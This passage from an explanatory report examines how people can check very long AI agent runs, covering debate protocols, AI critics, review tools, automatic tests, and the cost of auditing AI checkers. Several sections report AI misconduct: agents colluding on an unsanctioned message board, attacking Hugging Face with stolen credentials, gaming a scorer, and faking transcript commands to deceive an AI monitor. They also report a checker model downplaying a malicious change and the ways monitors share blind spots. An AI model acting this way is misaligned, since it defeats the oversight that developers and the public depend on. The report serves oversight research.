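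Requiring every node to pass also makes sound work more likely to be rejected as the tree grows. If people wrongly reject 1% of sound nodes, a flawlessly completed task with 1,365 nodes will produce about 14 false alarms.

### Two models argue over where to look

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed training two models to argue before a human judge, with a reward only for the winner. Exposing the other model's mistakes helps a model win, so a model that detects a fault will point the judge to it. The judge reviews one line of argument instead of every possible one.

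*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from code review. One model writes a large change to a program, and a second model, the critic, claims that a certain function returns the wrong value. The first model defends the function by tracing it step by step. The critic objects to one step, a call to a code library, and the first model cites the library's documentation. The critic replies that the live system uses a different version. The judge only has to look up the version number, without reading the rest of the change.

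In the 1,024-hour example, the critic would choose the faulty branch at each of the five levels, and the judge would check six nodes. Irving and colleagues describe a similar search for an error in a count of primes. One model gives the number of primes in a range and in its lower half. If the total is wrong, the count for at least one half must also be wrong, and the opponent identifies which. After 20 halvings, a dispute about a million numbers is reduced to whether one number is prime.

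The method rests on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie. In a small test, two competing agents took turns revealing pixels of a handwritten digit to an image classifier. With only six pixels revealed, the competition raised the classifier's accuracy from 59% to 89%. But a fault in a long piece of agent work may be much harder to find than a pixel that helps identify a digit.

### When neither debater can find the flaw

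A critic may know that an argument is wrong without knowing where. Barnes and Christiano found this problem in debates between people, which they describe in *Debate update*. Their simplest example is RSA-2048, a very large number. A quick test shows that it has prime factors, but finding them is extremely hard. A dishonest debater can claim that it has none and split that claim into two parts, that there are no factors below a certain value and that there are none above it. The honest debater knows that at least one part is false but can't say which without finding a factor, and splitting the range further doesn't help.

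Barnes and Christiano could construct such "obfuscated arguments" for every physics question they were studying, as well as in number theory. The judge couldn't easily dismiss an argument for being long, because honest ones were long too. Two honest arguments had about 30 steps each with less than half of the argument laid out, and the judge often needed to be at least 99% sure of a step to side with the honest debater. Barnes and Christiano concluded that people can trust a large argument only if a random search would be likely to find a flaw, or if it would take many flaws to make the conclusion false. Neither condition holds for a 1,024-hour task with one well-hidden fault, and the critic can't guide the judge to that fault any better than chance.

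One reply is to give up splitting and have the debaters write out the full argument in steps that a person could judge, as in a 2024 protocol called doubly-efficient debate. For a program, that would mean documentation explaining why every piece works. An honest debater can then win without solving an impossible problem, but *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* notes that the written argument can be too long even for an AI to produce.

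Prover-estimator debate also splits claims into parts, but it changes which model has to find the error. One model, the prover, divides its claim into smaller ones, and the other, the estimator, gives each a probability of being true. The prover then picks one probability and labels it too high or too low, and the debate continues on that smaller claim until a person judges the last one. The prover gets a larger reward the further off the estimator was, provided the prover chose the right direction.

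Suppose one of four smaller claims is false and neither model can identify it. The estimator gives each a one-in-four chance of being false. Whichever true claim the prover picks, the estimate is off by only a quarter, and if the same thing happens at the next level, by at most a sixteenth. After five levels the error is about 1 in 1,024, so the prover gains almost nothing by hiding the flaw. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an estimator can be this accurate in general with computing power comparable to the prover's, as long as each split has few parts. The bound on the computing power needed grows very fast with the number of parts, and one factor in it rises from about 4,000 for four parts to 17 million for eight.

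The protection can also hurt honest provers, because the estimator can give low probabilities to the parts of a correct argument. The proof that an honest prover wins therefore requires a stable argument, in which small changes to the probabilities of the parts can't change the conclusion much. For example, if two thirds of studies find that a drug works, a quarter of those studies would have to be wrong before the majority disappeared. A program that fails if any part is wrong is much less stable, and for such arguments the theorem doesn't guarantee any reduction in computing compared with writing everything out. An early version of the paper made an error in defining stability that undermined its main theorem, and the July 2026 version corrects it.

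These results are for idealised debaters, and training real agents this way may turn out differently. If the theory carries over, an agent would have to support its code with enough overlapping tests that the case for the program holds even if some tests prove worthless. Correct code without that support could lose the debate and earn no reward.

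## AI assistance and automatic tests in place of human hours

A debate saves human time by directing the judge to the disputed step. Developers also use models in simpler ways, to summarise long runs, flag suspect steps or critique the result. On some tasks, software can test whether the work succeeded, so nobody has to look at the run.

### How fast the savings must grow

An assistant that halves checking time once delays the crossover date by one doubling of task length, or 3.6 months at METR's latest pace. To postpone the date indefinitely, the human hours spent checking each hour of work must keep halving at least as fast as task length doubles. *Superintelligent Software Engineering* (2026) sets a similar condition for managing code written by agents: the cost of governing each change must fall as changes become more frequent.

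Suppose the checking ratio halves every $H$ months while task length doubles every $D$ months. With a flat budget $B$ and a round that costs $C_0$ at the starting date, the earlier formula becomes

$$t^* = t_0 + \frac{\log_2 (B/C_0)}{1/D - 1/H}$$

When $H$ equals $D$, the human hours needed for a round never rise. The next table applies this to the earlier example of 1,000 outcome checks on 27-hour tasks, with task length doubling every 3.6 months. Its results, like the earlier dates, are illustrations.

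| Checking ratio halves every | $2 million is enough until | $200 million is enough until |
|---|---|---|
| (never) | February 2027 | February 2029 |
| 12 months | April 2027 | February 2030 |
| 6 months | July 2027 | July 2032 |
| 4 months | July 2029 | 2049 |
| 3.6 months | indefinitely | indefinitely |

In the last row, tasks would be about 2,700 hours long after two years, and a person would still have only 5.4 hours to check each one, the time it now takes to check a 27-hour task. That is about seven seconds of checking per hour of work, and the check would have to stay as accurate as before.

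*Superintelligent Software Engineering* proposes that people spend their effort on the few decisions rather than the many changes. This could meet the condition if the number of decisions that need a person grows far more slowly than the work. In Liang's model, that happens only where one high-level choice settles many smaller ones.

### A critic that found bugs in 2024

OpenAI tested AI help for evaluators with CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 trained to point out errors in ChatGPT's code. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, had contractors insert subtle bugs into that code and describe each one, so that the researchers knew what a good critique should mention. The contractors then ranked critiques of the altered code. The researchers trained a reward model on these rankings and used it to train CriticGPT.

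CriticGPT caught many more of the inserted bugs than contractors who reviewed the code unaided. These contractors had a median of five years' experience with Python and took a median of about 50 minutes per review. McAleese and colleagues think they did worse mainly because they wrote shorter reviews. Contractors who started from CriticGPT's critique wrote more thorough reviews than those working unaided. They caught about as many bugs as CriticGPT alone but reported fewer that did not exist, so they mostly helped by filtering out false claims.

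A second experiment gives a rough estimate of the hours saved. CriticGPT examined ChatGPT training data that a contractor had rated "flawless", most of which was not code. Whenever it reported a problem, a person reviewed the answer using the critique. In 24% of these cases, the reviewer found that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. When people re-rated "flawless" answers without critiques, they gave similarly poor ratings only 6% of the time. Finding one bad answer therefore took about four human reviews instead of 17, which offsets two doublings of task length, or about seven months of growth. Some of the difference may be because reviewers who had just read a critique marked down answers that deserved their rating.

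It is unclear whether the same saving would apply to agent runs. The code samples were short, and the researchers did not test bugs spread across many parts of a program. Longer critiques caught more bugs but also contained more false claims, which people must spend time dismissing. The researchers also did not train a model on the improved judgments to see whether it behaved better, because that would have been too expensive.

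### Reviewers who became more confident

Tools that help people read agent runs have saved much less time. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) presents an interface that lists the task's requirements, whether the agent has met each one, and what it assumed, with each entry linked to the relevant part of the run. Twelve employees of a large technology company judged answers from a web-browsing agent, half of them with this interface and half with an ordinary display of the agent's steps.

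The new interface cut the average time per answer from 233 to 221 seconds, which would delay the crossover date by about eight days. People judged 77% of the answers correctly with it and 73% without it, a difference of two answers out of 48. However, when people accepted a wrong answer, their average confidence was higher with the new interface, at 4.8 on a seven-point scale compared with 3.6 without it. The interface put a green check mark beside a requirement whenever the agent's record indicated success, even if the record was wrong.

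The study was too small to measure a modest time saving reliably, and with a soft limit of five minutes per answer, there was little time to save. Many participants also did the task themselves in a browser, which may have hidden the benefit. But the rise in misplaced confidence is a problem for training, because a developer who gave more weight to confident judgments would amplify these mistakes.

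Relying on AI help is most harmful when the AI is wrong. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) tested this on 122 questions where a model had low confidence. One form of assistance raised human accuracy by 17 percentage points on questions the model had answered correctly, but by only five points on those it had answered wrongly, a gain that could have been due to chance. When people saw the model's wrong answers directly, they adopted them more than half the time. In the 2025 study *Human-AI Complementarity*, raters who saw a model's verdict and reasoning did worse than unaided raters when the model was wrong. Showing them two contrasting outputs seemed to prevent this, which is some support for debate.

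Results were better in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), which tested people reviewing court rulings against defendants who had not responded to a lawsuit. Reviewers caught most of the AI's mistakes, and they gained more accuracy from its correct advice than they lost by following its bad advice. A legal requirement that a reviewer can look up in the case file is probably easier to check independently than an agent's claim about a large program.

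### Code review with AI help everywhere

Reviewers at a large software company are struggling to keep up, even though most developers there already use AI to review code. Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026) interviewed 24 of the company's developers and received 2,590 survey responses in July and August 2026 for *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*. Of those surveyed, 82% had used AI for review. Among those who answered the relevant questions, 68% said it made them faster, 11% said it made them slower, and 78% said it improved the quality of their reviews.

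Even so, 56% said that keeping up with the volume of changes had become harder since colleagues began writing code with AI, and 22% said it had become easier. None of the researchers' four measures of AI review use and exposure was associated with less difficulty keeping up, and people who used AI for review reported slightly more difficulty. The most likely explanation is that developers with the heaviest loads turn to AI for help. One interviewee built a review agent after realising that code review could fill an eight-hour day.

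A survey at one point in time can't show how hard these developers would have found the work without AI. The response rate was 9%, and only 1% of respondents had no experience of AI review, which left almost nobody to compare the rest with. The answers are consistent with a tool that shortens each review while the amount to review grows even faster. Large changes had become more common according to 60% of respondents and rarer according to 13%. Automated review also spread at the company that He and colleagues studied, while the load per human reviewer doubled.

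Reviewers may also be changing what they check. In the survey by Newman and colleagues, 71% said their reviews had shifted towards higher-level concerns such as a change's design and purpose. *Superintelligent Software Engineering* recommends this kind of shift, and interviewees said AI made it possible by catching small errors. But 35% of those surveyed also said they reviewed less thoroughly than they wanted at least half the time. The shift therefore reflects both a sensible division of labour and a lack of time.

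### Runs too long for anyone to read

Some agent runs are already so long that people can read them only with AI help. *Transect* (Pilditch, Voudouris and colleagues, 2026) describes software for reviewing such runs from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models. The paper applies the software to a run in which an agent carried out a machine-learning research project and wrote a paper about it. The agent and the 79 sub-agents it launched produced about 13 million tokens. At the reading speed assumed earlier, a person would need about 680 hours, or 17 weeks of full-time work, to read them.

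Transect puts the run on a timeline. Ordinary software extracts recorded facts, such as when the main agent launched a sub-agent or received a message from a person. An AI model then labels what the main agent was doing at each step, using categories the evaluators defined, and each label links to the original text. The timeline showed that writing and reviewing the paper took about three quarters of the tokens. Of the main agent's 580 outputs, only two counted as forming a hypothesis. The reviewers also found that they could not confirm 18 of the paper's 46 references, compared with 4 of 69 in a human-written paper on the same question.

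An overview like this can direct a reviewer to the parts worth reading, but its accuracy is unknown. The labelling model, Claude Opus 4.7, labelled each output five times and gave the same answer every time for 82% of them. The labels are therefore repeatable, but they could still be wrong. Checking their accuracy would require labels from human experts, which Pilditch and colleagues did not have. They also note that the agent may have formed hypotheses during steps labelled as something else. They did not measure how much time Transect saves a reviewer.

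METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes such a review done under time pressure. In July 2026, about 1,200 agents taking an OpenAI hacking test found a way to communicate through an unsanctioned message board. About 700 of them then attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Two METR staff and a contractor spent six days at OpenAI studying about 1,300 transcripts, many of them several million tokens long. Even at one million tokens each, reading them all would take one person more than 30 years of full-time work.

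The investigators gave most of the reading to agents running OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and these agents often managed sub-agents. The computing cost about $400,000, or roughly $300 per transcript, enough to pay a specialist for an hour and a half at $200 an hour. The agents wrote more than a thousand pages of analysis and picked out excerpts for the investigators to inspect by hand.

METR could not have done the work in that time without AI, but considers its reliance on these agents a serious limitation. One agent missed a large amount of data while preparing a chart, and another described differences between two datasets that did not exist. The investigators did not notice some errors for some time. Spot-checking was hard because a single message or line of reasoning made little sense out of context, and the agents' reports were difficult to follow. AI can cut reading time enormously, but these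 savings meet the condition for postponing crossover only if accuracy holds up, and in this case it did not.

### Tests and proof checkers

With automatic outcome checks, no person has to judge each result. A coding agent can earn its reward by passing tests, and a mathematics model by giving the right number or by writing a proof in a formal language that passes a proof checker, a program that verifies every step. These checks already supply much of the reward in coding and mathematics.

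For such tasks, the crossover date calculated from human outcome checks is irrelevant. A formal proof may run to a thousand pages, but a person only has to confirm that it proves the intended statement, which doesn't usually get longer as the proof does. If a developer asks an agent to make a program faster without changing its results, software can time both versions and compare their output, whether the agent worked for an hour or a month.

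As with rubrics, people write the tests once per task instead of once per run. If writing a set of tests takes 40 hours and agents make 10,000 attempts at the task, the human time comes to about 14 seconds per attempt. Total human time still grows as developers add new and longer tasks. AI can write some of the tests, but people then have to check them.

Scale AI's *New Frontier of AI*, a talk abstract, describes much the same divide that Epoch AI found, with rapid progress where correctness is easy to check and limited progress in work such as research planning. If that pattern lasts, the crossover date will matter mainly for work without good tests.

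### What a passing result leaves out

Tests cover only the requirements that someone has written a test for. In *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main*, project maintainers reviewed 296 AI-written changes from five models, without knowing which changes were human-written, and rejected about half of those that had passed the automatic tests. After adjustment for the maintainers' inconsistency, the models' average score was 24 percentage points lower under human review than under the tests.

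Scores under human review also rose about 10 percentage points a year more slowly than test scores. This is only weak evidence that the tests were becoming a worse guide, because the difference shrinks to about four points, with a very wide margin of error, when the comparison includes only models that were the best available at their release. The agents also had a single attempt and could not respond to comments, which a human contributor normally would. METR thinks better instructions could fix many of the problems, and a developer could add tests for some of them.

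Tests can also reject good work. OpenAI, writing about flaws in coding benchmarks, notes that tests from open-source projects are sometimes too strict because developers wrote them to check one particular change, not every valid solution. Training on such a test penalises a model for solving the problem differently. Wrongful rejections were rare in METR's sample, where maintainers reviewed failed changes for 27 problems and found a valid change for only one problem.

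A more serious problem is that agents look for ways to pass without doing the work, as the coding agent did when it stored a compiler's answers in a table. The agents in the July incident went much further. They had to break into a program and retrieve a secret string as proof, but many had programs that nobody could break into in the intended way. Within hours of setting up the message board, they worked out how to calculate the string without breaking in. Submitting it would have earned full marks because OpenAI's scorer checked only the string.

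The agents did not know this. They believed that an AI model would read their transcripts to see how they had obtained the string, so they looked for ways to deceive it. They learned to make the transcript show a different command from the one they had run, and about 7% of the transcripts contained such fakes. All the fakes the investigators found were small experiments and easy to spot. METR concludes that the attack on Hugging Face was mainly an attempt to learn how the scorer worked. Adding a transcript reader to an outcome test therefore gives agents a reason to falsify the transcript, which human readers also depend on.

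Even an accurate pass or fail result provides at most one bit of information about a long run. At the speeds assumed earlier, an agent writes about 540,000 tokens during a 27-hour task and 54 million during a 2,700-hour task, but training receives at most one bit from either result. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) surveyed 1,547 papers on agents and long tasks and found this problem in both training and evaluation. Researchers usually respond with some form of step-by-step supervision. If no test exists for a step, a person or an AI model has to score it.

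### Will checkers improve as fast as agents?

Supporters of AI checking expect that the progress that lets agents take on longer tasks will also produce better checkers. McAleese and colleagues argue that AI help is essential because models and AI critics will keep getting more intelligent while people will not. As a small example, OpenAI's article on coding benchmarks reports that flaws in tests have become easier to detect as models have improved.

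Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, measured how much an overseer's success depends on its ability relative to the model it oversees. They had AI models play four games in which one side tries to defeat oversight and the other tries to prevent that. They rated the models' general ability on the chess Elo scale, where a player rated 400 points above another should win about ten games for every one it loses. The table gives their estimates of how often oversight succeeds when the overseer is rated 400 points below the model it oversees.

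| Game | What the overseer has to do | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Wargames | stop an AI from escaping in a role-played scenario | 9.4% |
| Backdoor Code | spot a hidden flaw in a program that passes its tests | 10.0% |
| Mafia | identify the secret enemy in a group discussion | 13.5% |
| Debate | decide which of two debaters is right | 51.7% |

The Debate figure is the least encouraging of the four, because a judge guessing at random would be right half the time. Success generally falls further as the gap widens.

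These estimates already allow for help from intermediate models. A trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then oversees a stronger one still, and so on. The chain works only if every link does, so its success rate is

$$p = \prod_{j=1}^{n} \frac{1}{1+10^{(H_j-G_j)/400}}$$

where $G_j$ and $H_j$ are the overseer's and the overseen model's ratings in that game at step $j$. Shorter steps make each link more reliable but require more links. Ten links that each hold 95% of the time all hold only 60% of the time.

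Some of the detailed results favor AI oversight. In three of the games, more capable models improved more as overseers than as opponents, and in Debate and Wargames the opponents hardly improved. The exception was hiding flaws in code, mainly because more capable models were more likely to write flaws that worked. Their working flaws were no better hidden than those of weaker models. The games are also a harder test than ordinary checking, since Engels and colleagues instructed one side to deceive, whereas most faults in agents' work are probably honest mistakes. But the role-play is weak evidence of what a model would do if it really wanted to avoid oversight.

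A developer can close the gap in ability by having its newest model check its newest agents. Critics of AI checking say that a checker built from the same model, or trained on similar data, is likely to miss the same things. The clearest example comes from the July investigation. One agent used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change to Hugging Face's code under an innocent-sounding description. The GPT-5.6 Sol agent that summarised the incident did not make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. A second GPT-5.6 Sol agent, asked to review the behaviour, suggested that the summary might have made it sound too serious, because other agents on the message board had approved the change.

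METR found that GPT-5.6 Sol often adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript it was reading. About 5% of the agents in the attack were also running GPT-5.6 Sol, and the investigators could not rule out that the model had lied in its analysis, though they saw no sign of it. In the Transect example, Claude Opus 4.7 was both the agent and the model that labelled its work. Nobody repeated either analysis with a different model, so neither case shows that a different model would have done better.

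Shared blind spots limit what a developer can gain by adding checkers. Suppose each checker misses 10% of faults. If their mistakes are independent, three checkers together miss only 0.1%. But if 5% of faults are of a kind that none of them can recognise, they will miss at least 5% however many similar checkers the developer adds. Training makes this worse because agents learn to exploit what their checkers miss, so a growing share of the remaining faults is of a kind the checkers can't recognise.

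Developers can reduce the overlap by using checkers from several companies, giving them information the agent did not have, such as the grader's code, or instructing them to look for misconduct. None of these guarantees independence, because models from different companies learn from much of the same text. Chen, Wang and Qu warn of a related risk in research on long tasks. If the scores used to train and evaluate agents rest on the same assumptions about what counts as progress, the evaluation will not reveal errors in those assumptions.

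Developers still need some human checks, if only to measure what the AI checkers miss. The checkers will probably become more skilled, as supporters say, but greater skill does not remove a blind spot that training has taught the agent to exploit, and another AI check may not reveal it.

### What auditing an AI checker costs

Verifying a problem that a checker reports takes much less time than verifying that a run has no problems. If the checker reports that an agent skipped a test at a certain step, a person can go to that step and look. But if it reports no problems, the person has to check the whole run to find out what it missed.

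Better checkers make this second kind of audit more expensive. If 2% of an agent's runs are faulty and the checker catches 90% of those, about 0.2% of the runs it approves will be faulty. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is no higher than that, people would have to check about 1,500 approved runs and find no faults. At the earlier price of $1,080 per check for 27-hour tasks, this would cost $1.6 million. For 1,000-hour tasks, it would cost $60 million. If the checker caught 99% of faults, confirming the lower rate would take about 15,000 checks and cost $16 million for 27-hour tasks.

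Planting faults is cheaper, because the auditor already knows where they are. If a checker catches all of 299 planted faults, its catch rate for faults of that kind is at least 99%, with 95% confidence. If each takes two hours to plant, at $200 an hour, the test costs about $120,000. But people can plant only the faults they think of, and McAleese and colleagues found that their inserted bugs differed from the errors ChatGPT made naturally. Planting a convincing fault in a long agent run may also require understanding much of the project.

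A developer therefore also needs people to check some randomly chosen approved runs in each round. The cost of these checks grows with task length, so the audit has its own crossover date. With 299 checks a round, as in the earlier spot-checking example, a $2 million budget would be enough until about September 2027, and $200 million until about September 2029. AI could help the auditors work faster, but their findings would then depend partly on the kind of model they were auditing.
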